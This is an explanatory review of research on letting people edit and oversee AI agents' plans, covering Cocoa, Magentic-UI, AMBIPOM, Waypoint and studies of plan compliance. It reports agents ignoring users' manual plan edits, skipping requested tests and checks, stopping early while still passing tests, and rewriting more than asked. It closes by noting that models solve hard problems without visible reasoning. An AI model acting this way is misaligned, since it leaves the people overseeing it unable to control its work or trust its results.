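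Cocoa runs plans like a computational notebook, a document in which programmers run pieces of code one at a time and see each result below the code. The researcher can run the whole plan or a single step, and can tell the agent to pause after the current step. The agent stops at any step assigned to her, highlights it in orange and waits for her to supply the result. If one of its own steps fails, such as when a search finds no papers, it alerts her so that she can retry the step or take it over.

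Horvitz's LookOut had to estimate when its user would want to be involved, whereas a Cocoa user decides much of this in advance by choosing which steps to do herself.

Each step's output opens in a sidebar, where the researcher can remove a paper or add one the agent missed. The next step uses her edited version.

### One plan and two edits

In an invented example, a researcher wants to know how well green roofs cool buildings. The agent does the first four steps of the plan, and she does the last.

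| Step | Plan as proposed | Plan after she rewrites step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List topics related to the question | List topics related to the question |
| 2 | Search for papers on these topics | List the leading authors on these topics |
| 3 | Find more papers like those in step 2 | Find recent papers by these authors |
| 4 | Summarise how much each roof lowered the temperature | Summarise each author's main findings |
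| 5 | Explain why the results differ | Explain why the results differ |

Before running anything, she decides to start from the leading authors and rewrites step 2. Step 3 no longer makes sense, because step 2 will not produce papers. Cocoa is designed to detect this. It replaces the steps after the edited one with new ones that complete the plan. Here that repairs step 3, but it also replaces step 4, which would still have worked and was closer to her question than the new version. She has to notice this and change the wording back.

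She then runs steps 1 and 2. The topics from step 1 include green walls, which she doesn't want, so she deletes that topic. The authors in step 2 came from the old list, so she runs step 2 again and then tells Cocoa to run the remaining steps. The agent completes steps 3 and 4 and stops at step 5. If she had noticed the mistake only after running the whole plan, rerunning step 2 would have made Cocoa automatically rerun the steps after it.

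Feng and colleagues do not say what happens to earlier corrections during a rerun. If she had added an author to the output of step 2 by hand, the rerun might drop that person from the list.

### Easier to steer, but were the results better?

Feng and colleagues tested Cocoa between October and December 2024 with 16 researchers, 14 PhD students and two postdocs, in computer science and related fields. Each participant spent 25 minutes using Cocoa on an open question from their own project, and 25 minutes on another question using an ordinary chat window beside the same editor. Both systems used the same agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could search and summarise millions of papers. The team varied the order of the two systems and randomly assigned the questions to them.

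| Measure | Chat | Cocoa | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I could easily steer the system" (median, out of 5) | 3 | 4 | 0.005 |
| Ease of use (median, out of 5) | 4.5 | 4 | 1.000 |
| General utility (median, out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Share of time reading the agent's output | 54.1% | 33.6% | below 0.001 |
| Share of time correcting output or doing steps | 3.1% | 15.2% | below 0.001 |
| Share of time planning | 17.4% | 21.5% | 0.33 |

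No participant rated Cocoa lower than chat for steering. The ratings fit how participants spent their time, since with Cocoa they spent less of it reading passively and more of it making corrections. One participant explained that chat offers no concrete steps to return to when something goes wrong.

Feng and colleagues also conclude that Cocoa did not sacrifice ease of use. The ratings do not contradict this, but the median for chat was half a point higher, and 16 people are too few to establish that the two systems were equally easy to use. Participants watched a six-minute video about Cocoa and practised with it for about ten minutes, but got no training for chat because it was already familiar.

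The study found no improvement in the quality of the results. Its "general utility" measure combined participants' own ratings of whether the output was useful and whether they gained new insights and better understood possible solutions. Participants ended each task by writing a short summary with next steps, but no independent expert graded these summaries. In a fair test of quality, specialists would have scored them without knowing which system each came from.

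The chat window also differed from Cocoa in having no editable plan, no steps for the user and no sidebar for correcting results, so the study cannot separate the benefit of interleaving from the benefit of having a visible plan. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline with an editable plan but no step-by-step execution would have shown more precisely what helped.

Participants completed 86 steps in Cocoa. They edited 28 of these (32.6%), reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted four. They also removed about one in six of the papers, topics and other items that the agent found, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign of reasonable precision. The true precision may be lower, because participants had only 25 minutes and may have left irrelevant papers on the list without checking them. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, so users may now need to make fewer corrections.

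### A week with real projects

In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent, including those that Cocoa had assigned to them. Some were curious about what the agent would do, and one said she had too little time to do any steps herself.

Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa on their own research for a week, with a target of at least 90 minutes. They kept more steps for themselves, such as close reading, running experiments and working out what was new about an idea. One had the agent look up key papers, added material from her interview notes, and then had the agent propose interventions based on both. Another usually did the final step himself because it concerned the main innovation and, he said, "I don't trust the agent".

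The week-long study gives a better picture of how people divide work with an agent than a 25-minute task does, but it had no comparison system. Feng and colleagues give no figures for the change in assignments, and the people who volunteered for another week may have liked Cocoa more than the others did.

Participants also reported two problems that earlier planners had faced. Some wanted to keep steps that replanning had replaced, because the results were still useful. Others could not see what information the agent was using. Cocoa uses existing plans in a document as examples when it writes new ones, so an edit to one plan can influence a later one, but the screen did not show this.

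### Magentic-UI: replanning with the user's approval

Microsoft Research's Magentic-UI applies co-planning to tasks such as ordering food or collecting information from websites. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a lead agent, the Orchestrator, that writes a plan and gives each step to a specialised agent, such as a web-browsing or coding agent, or to the user.

The user can edit individual steps, request changes in words or ask for a new plan. The Orchestrator then updates the plan, and work begins only when the user accepts it. If the plan stops working during execution, the Orchestrator writes a new one and asks for approval again. The user can also interrupt at any time and take over the browser.

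Cocoa users mark in advance where the agent should stop, but Magentic-UI users normally don't. Magentic-UI's Orchestrator has instructions to do its best with the other agents before asking for help. Mozannar and colleagues settled on the wording of these instructions through informal testing, because they had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile. A separate safeguard requests approval for actions that may be irreversible.

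Magentic-UI's developers tested the effect of help by having a language model play the user on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that may require web browsing, files or code. The system completed 30.3% of the tasks alone, 42.6% when a stronger model played the user, and 51.9% when the simulated user had a human-written plan for solving each task.

The larger gain, 21.6 percentage points, is hard to credit to co-planning because the simulated user also supplied the final answer when Magentic-UI had none, which happened in 18% of the tasks. If most of those answers were right, they account for much of the improvement. Real users also seldom have a written solution to the task they delegate.

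Twelve people then tried Magentic-UI for an hour each. They gave it an average usability score of 74.58 out of 100, but only five said they would like to use it frequently. Seven edited plans before execution, usually to add their own preferences. Ten changed the plan while the agents were working, with mixed success. Three were disappointed when the system did not adopt their changes, and one complained that it had "a set idea of what it wanted to do".

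Four participants wanted to return to a completed step, change it and continue from there, which Cocoa allows. Mozannar and colleagues had described Cocoa as unable to replan once planning was over, but the 2026 version can replan after some steps have run.

### Who can edit a plan in commercial agents?

Commercial coding agents usually present a plan before they change any files. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user can approve the plan, comment on it or open it in a text editor and change any step, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Cursor's *Plan Mode* describes editing the plan through chat or in a text file, and users can also add or remove individual to-dos in the built-in editor. Users of Junie, a coding agent from JetBrains, can open the saved plan in an editor and revise it as often as they like before approving it.

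Other products mainly let users comment on the plan. Replit says users can ask Replit Agent to revise the plan, cancel it or start building. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* mentions an "Edit plan" button for its research agent, but Popular Science's *How to use Google Deep Research to save hours of time* reports that the button returns the user to the chat, where each suggestion produces a revised plan. Google describes no way to change the plan after the research has started.

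OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* says users can modify the plan beforehand and interrupt the work to change its focus or sources. It does not say whether they can edit individual steps by hand.

Users of all these products can do more than approve or reject a plan, but they can often skip the review altogether. On several of Anthropic's subscriptions, Claude Code normally starts in a mode where a second model checks the agent's actions and the user sees few permission requests. In April 2026, Anthropic also tried a more detailed form of review called Ultraplan, which let users comment on individual sections of a plan in the browser. Anthropic has since removed the feature, and its notice *Ultraplan is no longer available* gives no specific reason.

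### What happened to automatic repair?

When an operator dragged an activity in MAPGEN, the program used stored constraints to calculate which other activities had to move. Most plans in these newer systems are lists of sentences that don't formally record how one step depends on another. Ronacher (2025) found, for example, that a Claude Code plan is a text file with no further structure.

Suppose a programmer edits step 2 of such a plan so that an application stores times in Greenwich Mean Time, while step 5 still tests for local time. MAPGEN's engine would have enforced a constraint between the two steps. Here the programmer or the language model has to detect the conflict. A comment such as "use Greenwich Mean Time" may be safer than a direct edit, because the model can revise both steps. But the model may also rewrite parts the programmer wanted to keep.

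An edit may not even take effect. In *Models ignore manual plan edits*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user describes correcting the locations where an agent was supposed to save some documents. The agent still used the old locations. One user's account does not show how common the problem is, but an editable plan is supposed to prevent this kind of failure.

Cocoa comes closest to rebuilding MAPGEN's repair function. Unlike MAPGEN, it can handle a change from papers to authors without a rule written for it, because it uses a language model. But the model only judges whether the later steps still make sense, so it may miss a conflict or create one. Cocoa replanned 14 times in the lab study, but Feng and colleagues do not report how often the new steps were right. They also shortened the plans to about three steps to fit the session, so there was usually little to repair.

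Cocoa also replaces the steps that follow a major edit, whereas MAPGEN tries to keep changes small. It can't show in advance which edits are possible or prove that a request conflicts with the rest of the plan, so a user learns that a search was hopeless only when the agent runs it.

Cocoa also repeats work unnecessarily, because it stores its plan as a sequence and reruns every step after a changed one, even steps that did not depend on it. One participant checked each result before continuing, partly to avoid such reruns. Feng and colleagues suggest letting plans branch, so that users could try a new direction without losing the old steps and their results.

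## AMBIPOM: comparing ways to edit an agent's plan

AMBIPOM, a research prototype from Megagon Labs, stores a plan as a graph that records which steps depend on which, whereas Cocoa keeps a plan as a list. Users can edit the graph in several ways. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods in a study with 13 people and in an automated experiment with 1,150 damaged plans.

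### A plan as a graph of subtasks

Each node in the graph is a subtask for one of four agents, which specialise in web search, mathematics, code and everyday reasoning. The node describes the subtask and lists its input and output variables. An edge carries the output of one node to the input of another. A language model, GPT-4o in the study, writes the first plan and revises it on request. The user can run nodes one at a time and inspect their results. An earlier tool from the same group, *AIPOM* (2025), already combined a chat window with an editable graph.

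One question in the user study asked for the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball players, the 1995 and 2023 winners of an award. The following six-node plan for answering it is an invented example.

| Node | Agent | Subtask | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Find the 1995 winner | – | winner_1 |
| 2 | Search | Find the 2023 winner | – | winner_2 |
| 3 | Search | Find the first winner's birthplace | winner_1 | town_1 |
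| 4 | Search | Find the second winner's birthplace | winner_2 | town_2 |
| 5 | Mathematics | Look up both towns' coordinates and calculate the distance | town_1, town_2 | distance |
| 6 | Everyday reasoning | State the answer in a sentence | distance | answer |

Node 5 is faulty because the mathematics agent cannot look anything up. The user wants to split the node into two, one to search for the coordinates and one to do the calculation.

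### Mode, scope and level

He and colleagues classify edits along three axes:

- Mode: the user either changes the graph directly or gives feedback in words for the planner to interpret.
- Scope: the edit concerns either the whole plan or a part the user has selected.
- Level: a low-level edit adds, changes or deletes a single item, while a high-level edit merges nodes, splits them or replans a section.

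The main differences are clearest in symbols. Let P be the old plan, S the selected part and f the user's written feedback. The new plan P′ is then one of the following:

Direct edit: P′ = apply(P, edits)

Feedback on the whole plan: P′ = planner(P, f)

Feedback on the selected part: P′ = planner(S, f) ⊕ (P \ S)

In the last line, P \ S is everything outside the selection, and ⊕ joins the revised part back onto it. The planner can neither see nor change anything outside S. He and colleagues deliberately withheld the rest of the plan and the conversation because extra details could distract the model and lead it to break the required format.

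### One change made four ways

The user could split node 5 in any of these ways.

| Method | What the user does | What else might change |
|---|---|---|
| Edits by hand | Adds a search node, fills it in, rewires the edges and rewrites node 5 | Nothing, though the user may forget an edge |
| Automatic split | Selects node 5 and chooses "auto-split" | The model may divide node 5 in the wrong place |
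| Feedback on node 5 | Selects it and writes "search for the coordinates first, then calculate" | The model may also alter the calculation |
| Feedback on the whole plan | Writes "split node 5 into a search and a calculation" | Any node, because the model rewrites all of them |

Editing a plan by hand takes about a dozen small operations. The other methods take a few seconds, but the user then has to check the result. If they gave feedback on the whole plan, they have to reread every node.

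The two methods that revise only node 5 work here because its connections to the other nodes can stay the same. The new pair of nodes must still accept town_1 and town_2 and produce "distance". If the model renamed that output "distance_km", AMBIPOM could not reconnect the new nodes to node 6 and the revision would fail.

Some edits require changes outside the selected part of the plan. Suppose the user wants the final sentence to name both towns and selects only node 6. That node now needs town_1 and town_2 as well, but AMBIPOM keeps a selected part's connections fixed. The user would have to select a larger part or draw the new edges by hand.

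### What the 13 participants did

The participants all worked at one industrial research lab and used language models at least daily. Each received eight faulty plans to repair and run, four in AMBIPOM and four in a baseline version with the same kind of interface. The baseline allowed only feedback on the whole plan and low-level edits by hand. About half the participants started with each version.

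| Average | Baseline | AMBIPOM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Completeness of the plan (out of 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per task | 8.16 | 8.26 |
| Mental effort of editing the graph (out of 7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Number of user operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |

The extra features did not produce better plans, although He and colleagues had expected them to. Participants answered 37 of 52 tasks correctly without the features and 33 of 52 with them, a difference too small to show that the features did any harm. Participants found editing the graph easier in AMBIPOM, although they performed more operations and took about as long.

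Participants typically combined methods, making a broad change in words, correcting details by hand and then running the plan again. When asked how they preferred to change a plan's structure, seven chose automatic merging and splitting, and nobody chose editing by hand. Participants still relied on hand edits for small changes when they knew exactly what they wanted. Ten of the 13 inspected and cleaned up a plan before running it, while the other three ran it early to find out what would fail.

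Of the 178 messages participants wrote to the planner, 169 gave instructions such as "split this node", and only nine described a problem for the planner to solve. So the participants did much of the planning themselves and used the language model mostly to edit the plans. The tasks may have encouraged this, since every plan contained an error to find.

He and colleagues explain participants' choice of editing method as a trade-off between effort, control and risk. In the baseline, participants rated hand edits as matching their intentions better than feedback in words (6.4 against 5.6 out of 7), but hand edits took more mental effort. One participant compared replanning the whole graph to "rolling a dice" and avoided it for fear that it would "blow up" the plan. Automatic merging and splitting were a compromise, because the user chose the nodes and the model did the rewriting.

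Participants also checked results less carefully as the session went on. Sessions lasted between 70 minutes and almost three hours, so fatigue is a likely cause. The study's ratings do not show that trust grew, although He and colleagues contrast the decline in checking with a rise in trust they report, from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 7. The first rating is for the accuracy of language models' information in general, and the second is for automatic merging and splitting. The decline in checking is more worrying for a tool like this, even though the evidence for it is the researchers' observations, because the easiest way to edit a plan is also the one that needs the most checking.

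### Rewriting everything worked better than rewriting a part

For the automated experiment, He and colleagues started with 200 correct plans and damaged them in known ways, for example by deleting a node. They then told the planner exactly how to undo the damage. The planner either rewrote the whole plan, rewrote a selected part, or produced a list of graph edits for the software to apply. In another version, it could see the whole plan but rewrote only the selected part.

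They ran the repaired plans for 50 mathematics problems to see how many gave the right answer.

| Repair requested | Whole plan | Selected part | Selected part, whole plan visible | List of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a node | 86.0% | 12.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% |
| Change a description | 86.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Change the agent | 86.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 86.0% |
| Merge nodes in sequence | 86.0% | 85.7% | 90.0% | 37.0% |
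| Merge parallel nodes | 76.0% | 2.0% | 40.0% | 16.7% |
| Average | 84.0% | 54.5% | 65.7% | 55.3% |

All four methods worked well when the repair was a new description or a different agent. They differed widely when the repair added a node or merged parallel nodes, which also requires changing the connections.

The percentages leave out revisions that the software could not apply, which raises the scores for lists of edits. Of the 250 lists, 53 contained an invalid operation. For changed descriptions, the 90.7% score represents 39 correct answers from 43 valid lists. Counting the seven invalid lists as failures lowers it to 78%, below the score for rewriting the whole plan. Counted the same way, the average for lists of edits falls from 55.3% to 43.6%.

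When the planner could change the connections around the selected part, more of its revisions could be joined to the rest of the plan, but the average share of correct answers fell from 54.5% to 18.7%.

The whole-plan method had the help of instructions that a real user might not provide. The researchers derived these instructions from the correct plan and referred to nodes by number. A user who knows only that something is wrong cannot write such instructions.

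He and colleagues therefore also tried 51 plans that an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had got wrong by itself. GPT-5.4 played the user, finding the fault and writing the feedback. Feedback on the whole plan led to correct answers in 20 cases, and feedback on a selected part in only one. The errors often affected several connections at once, so there was no single part to select. The newer GPT-5-mini produced only five faulty plans out of 200, compared with 51 from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which also wrote 16 that the software could not read. As planners improve, people will probably edit plans more often to suit their preferences than to fix errors, but the experiment covered only faulty plans.

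### Changes nobody asked for

The experiment also measured what share of the nodes outside the target stayed the same. Rewriting the whole plan preserved between 97.3% and 100% of them, depending on the repair, and about 98.5% overall. At the overall rate, rewriting the six-node example would change a node outside the target about once every 13 times.

This is much better than "rolling a dice" suggests. But the average could reflect minor rewordings or an occasional rewrite that ruins the plan, which is what the participant feared.

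When users selected part of a plan to edit, all the nodes outside the selection stayed the same in the experiment, but the planner could still make unnecessary changes inside it. An instruction that only gives a subtask to a different agent should leave the plan's structure unchanged. For these instructions, the structure differed from the correct one by an average of 0.62 edits after feedback on the selected part, compared with 0.005 after feedback on the whole plan. The planner had evidently restructured the selected part or its links to the rest of the plan.

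Small changes also add up. If every rewrite altered another 1.5% of the nodes that should have stayed the same, about a quarter of them would have changed after 20 rewrites. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) found a similar rate of damage to documents in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They had models make an edit and then reverse it ten times, for 20 edits in total, so a perfect editor would have returned the original. The three best models of early 2026 lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average.

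The same problem occurs when models edit code. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small bugs in 400 short programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair for each. Many models fixed the bug but rewrote much more than necessary. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the excess by about a third and slightly increased the number of successful repairs. A plan editor's instructions could easily include the same request, although nobody has shown that it works as well for plans.

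A larger study of coding agents is more reassuring. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) undid each block of a finished change separately and counted it as unnecessary if the tests still passed. On one benchmark, about 11% of the agents' blocks were unnecessary, slightly less than for human developers, though agents did worse than humans on a stricter check. Most of the unnecessary blocks still changed what the program did, so a reviewer cannot dismiss them as untidiness.

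In travel planning, a revised plan can be both stable and correct, although the AMBIPOM results might suggest that users have to choose between the two. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to revise an itinerary after a disruption such as a cancelled flight.

| Method | Feasible trips repaired | Arrangements kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the trip again from scratch | 96.0% | 65% |
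| Repair the old plan | 95.7% | 93% |

The repair program, which uses no language model, first replaces a small part of the plan and widens the repair only if that fails. TRIPS used a similar sequence to keep changes small. Both programs can use a formal model to check whether the repaired plan works, whereas AMBIPOM's planner has only ordinary-language descriptions and variable names.

### What TRIPS recorded about an edit

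TRIPS turned a requested modification into a necessary condition, something to delete and something to add. The split of node 5 could take the same form:

- Necessary condition: node 5 both looks up the coordinates and calculates the distance.
- Delete: the lookup from node 5.
- Add: a search node that supplies the coordinates to node 5.

If somebody had already split the node, the condition would fail and the program would not change the plan. AMBIPOM's lists of edits include deletions and additions but no such condition. The software rejects impossible operations, such as changing a node that does not exist, but carries out possible ones even if they are mistakes.

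Allen and Ferguson also used a planner to repair the rest of the plan after such an edit. AMBIPOM applies the operations in order without repairing the plan at the end, so an early mistake can make every later operation wrong. This may largely explain why lists of edits did poorly.

An explicit record also lets us define an unrequested change as any difference between the old and new plans that the user did not ask for and that the plan does not need in order to work. When AMBIPOM's planner rewrites a whole plan, the chat window lists the nodes it added or removed, but one participant still asked for a visual comparison of the two versions. He et al. recommend showing the effects of an edit before the user accepts it, with warnings about missing inputs and disconnected nodes.

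*RevGuard* (2026) brings explicit conditions back for language models that edit documents. Before an edit, the system draws up a contract that names the version to be edited, the files the agent may change, how much it may change and the passages that must stay unchanged. One language model proposes the contract and another reviews it, but ordinary software produces the final version. The agent cannot loosen the contract while its changes are pending. Such a contract could keep nodes 1 to 4 and node 6 word for word, but the plan could still fail, for example if the new calculation returned miles and node 6 reported them as kilometres.

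## Does involving people in an agent's plan improve the outcome?

The Cocoa and AMBIPOM studies compared ways of working on a plan, so neither had a group that left everything to the agent. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) included such a group in an experiment with 248 people. An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan for an everyday task and carried it out step by step in a simulation. People repaired some bad plans and spoiled some good ones, and on average they did about as well as the agent alone.

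### Four ways to divide the work

Each participant did six tasks under one of four conditions. In the first, the agent worked alone. In the second, participants could edit the plan beforehand by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps. In the third, they had to accept the plan but oversaw its execution. In the fourth, they could edit the plan and also oversaw its execution.

Participants oversaw the agent by checking one proposed action for each main step, such as a currency purchase with the amount filled in. They could accept the action, comment and get a new proposal, or choose an action by hand. Nobody could change the plan once execution had begun.

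Participants in a small pilot had rated three of the tasks as riskier than the others: exchanging currency, repaying a credit card and booking a television repair. The agent's first plans for these three were all faulty, while its plans for the other three were correct, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of risk from the effect of a faulty plan.

He and colleagues scored each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the final result was correct. The table gives the share of correct results.

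| Task (score of the first plan) | Agent alone | Person edits the plan | Person oversees execution | Person does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (2) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card (3) | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair (3) | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms (5) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights (5) | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan (5) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
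| Average | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The differences between the averages were not statistically significant. Editing did significantly lower the average quality of the plans, though only from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7.

### Two transactions in one step

In the currency task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan, shortened here, had two main steps.

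| Plan as proposed | Plan after the repair |
|---|---|
| 1. Log in | 1. Log in |
| 2. Conduct the transactions: buy euros, then sell dollars | 2. Buy euros |
| | 3. Sell dollars |

This agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so with the proposed plan it logged in, bought the euros and finished without selling any dollars. A participant could prevent this by splitting the second step in two.

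None of the 127 people who had to accept the plan got a correct result. Of these, 64 oversaw the execution, but they could no longer add the missing step when they saw what had happened. Only about one in nine of those who could edit the plan succeeded, although the tutorial had explained the rule about steps and actions.

A person who compares the plan with the request finds nothing missing, because the plan mentions both transactions, with the right amounts and in the right order. The error is in how the agent will interpret the numbering, which the text does not show.

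Software developers have described a similar difficulty with current coding agents. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners for *Waypoint*, who often checked whether an agent had understood the request rather than whether its proposal would work. One recalled a plan that could not work because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. MAPGEN's operators, by contrast, had software that checked many such constraints, and they had to defend the plan to specialists at an approval meeting.

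### When involvement helped and when it did harm

Involvement helped when people could still change the part that was wrong. The currency plan needed an edit before execution. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. People who oversaw that choice could correct it, which raised success, but only from 6% to 23%.

The alarm task shows the harm most clearly. The agent's plan was already correct, but success fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit it but not oversee its execution. He and colleagues do not report which edits caused the drop. Participants deleted steps 394 times across all the tasks, compared with 183 additions and 126 splits, so some deletions may have removed details the agent needed. Participants may also have felt they should change something because they had just practised editing in a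 tutorial.

He et al. conclude that involvement in execution brings more consistent benefits than involvement in planning, but the averages support this only weakly. Overseeing the execution made almost no difference when the plan was the agent's own (53% with oversight, 54% without). It helped when people had been able to edit the plan (56% with oversight, 47% without), possibly because they were repairing damage from their own edits.

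Participants who worked on the plan also reported more mental demand and frustration, and less confidence in it, than those who left it alone.

### Trust in plausible plans

Before execution, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust as "calibrated" if a participant trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower. They had expected editing to make people more critical. Calibration averaged about 50% in all four conditions, and a participant who trusted all six original plans would have scored exactly 50%.

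When people could not edit the plans, about 87% of their answers about the three faulty ones expressed trust. This figure overstates how gullible they were, because the credit-card plan, which scored only 3, still led to a correct result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone. People who trusted that plan were therefore usually right about the outcome, unlike those who trusted the unedited currency plan.

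Participants also risked no real money. They earned an extra £0.05 for each high-quality plan and each correct result. People moving 10,000 euros of their own would probably read more carefully.

### Do stronger models change the result?

GPT-3.5-turbo was a weak agent even with a good plan. Of 717 attempts with a plan that scored 5, 235 produced a wrong result, nearly always because the agent filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action. Current models make fewer of these mistakes, which leaves people less to fix but may make the remaining errors harder to notice.

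In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people still missed errors when they used Magentic-UI, which let them edit its plans. In one task, 12 participants asked how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find a child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

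In a second study, 12 people judged answers that Magentic-UI had already produced with GPT-4o, seeing one of three kinds of summary for each answer. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summary types, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, much as participants in the earlier experiment had trusted orderly plans.

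A third study tested an improved design with another 12 people. The design helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

Felder and colleagues used much stronger models. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, eight with Claude Sonnet 5 and eight with GPT-5.6 Sol. They planned one feature in the agent's ordinary plan mode and the other in Waypoint, an editor in which they could comment on any passage, reject an assumption or add a condition the finished work had to meet. The agents then built all 32 features without further help.

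Every version passed the researchers' tests, and so did 16 versions that agents built without a plan. Neither planning nor human review could therefore have raised the pass rate. But the tests covered only part of the work. One version passed even though the agent had stopped early and left out the planned changes to the web and mobile interfaces.

The tests also did not cover what the developers had added. One developer wanted deleted bookmarks to stay in the bin for 30 days, with the days remaining displayed, and the agent built this. An agent working alone could not have known about this preference. With strong models, the clearest benefit of involving people may be that they get the version they prefer. That was also one reason MAPGEN's operators rarely let the program build a whole plan.

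Better displays may still make people more confident in a plan without helping them understand it better. Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan than an ordinary one (3.88 versus 3.38 out of 5), but a short quiz showed no significant difference in their understanding. With 16 participants and three questions per plan, the quiz could easily have missed a modest improvement.

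### Does the agent follow the plan on the screen?

Reviewing a plan matters only if the plan affects what happens next. Mission staff turned an approved MAPGEN plan into commands for the rover. But a language-model agent usually keeps its plan as text among everything else it has read, and chooses each action as it goes.

Felder and colleagues traced 51 requests that developers had added to their accepted plans. The agents followed 31 of 33 in the Waypoint plans but only 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones. Most of the missed requests were for tests, final checks or working in small stages. For example, one developer added a final comparison of the result with every requirement to the plan, but the agent never made it.

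Waypoint told its agents to record evidence for each condition they could check, which may explain why they did better. But the two sets of requests differed, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Larger studies have used plans that no user had edited. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. They scored each run as follows:

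compliance = ∛(coverage × order × focus)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share that it started in the planned sequence. Focus is 1 unless the agent adds phases of its own. If an agent finds the code, patches it and stops, coverage and order are both 0.5. Its compliance is ∛0.25, or about 0.63, so an agent can score fairly high despite a serious omission, such as skipping all testing.

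The agents partly followed the plan and partly followed habits that Liu and colleagues attribute to training. When the plan left out reproducing the bug, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini tended to do it anyway. When the plan put reproduction after the patch, Devstral-small still did it first. All four models solved more problems with the standard plan than without one, and repeating the plan every five steps improved their results further. But an incomplete plan could lead to worse results than no plan, so users who delete steps that look unnecessary risk hurting the agent's performance.

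The length of the plan matters too. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write a plan and then work with it in view. A program counted a plan as followed only if the agent carried out every checkable step in order, though extra actions were allowed. The agents followed their plans in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. The table shows the results for one of the three models, Qwen3.6-35B.

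| Tasks | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Web browsing (Mind2Web) | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% | 5.4% |
| Fixing software bugs | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% | 3.6% |

The other two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B, showed a similar decline with a few exceptions. Some of the decline comes from the scoring, because one skipped step fails the whole plan. An agent with an independent 80% chance of carrying out each step would follow a five-step plan 33% of the time and a ten-step plan 11% of the time. The checking program also agreed only weakly with human judges, and the judges agreed with each other only slightly better.

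Departing from a plan can be sensible, and following one does not guarantee success. In *The Default Trap* (2026), the supplied plans strongly influenced what one model looked up first in a set of retail tasks. Yet the model succeeded in 80.0% of the tasks without a plan, and in 77.8% and 75.6% with two different plans. Oota and colleagues also had a language model rate the plans for the household tasks, and these ratings barely predicted which tasks would succeed. A reviewer may therefore learn little about the result from how good a plan looks.

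One remedy is to let ordinary software control the sequence. Oota and colleagues tried programs that give the model one part of the plan at a time, so that it cannot change the order. With a program that divided each task into subgoals, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 84% of the household tasks, compared with 48% when it only had its plan in view. It still reached its action limit before finishing many of the plans. Such a program can enforce the order of steps, but unlike MAPGEN's constraint engine, it does not check whether the steps are compatible.

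### Reviewing plans for longer tasks

Agents now take on much longer tasks than booking a flight. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

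If an agent presents a 27-hour job as five steps, each step stands for more than five hours of skilled work, and the reviewer sees very little of what the agent will decide. If it lists a hundred steps, few people will read them all, and the agent may not follow them all. In the interviews by Felder and colleagues, six of the ten practitioners already skimmed plans, limited their reading time or simply approved them. Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18 minutes in Waypoint, compared with 8 in the ordinary plan mode, and those plans covered only one feature.

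Watching the agent's reasoning as it works may not make up for this. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

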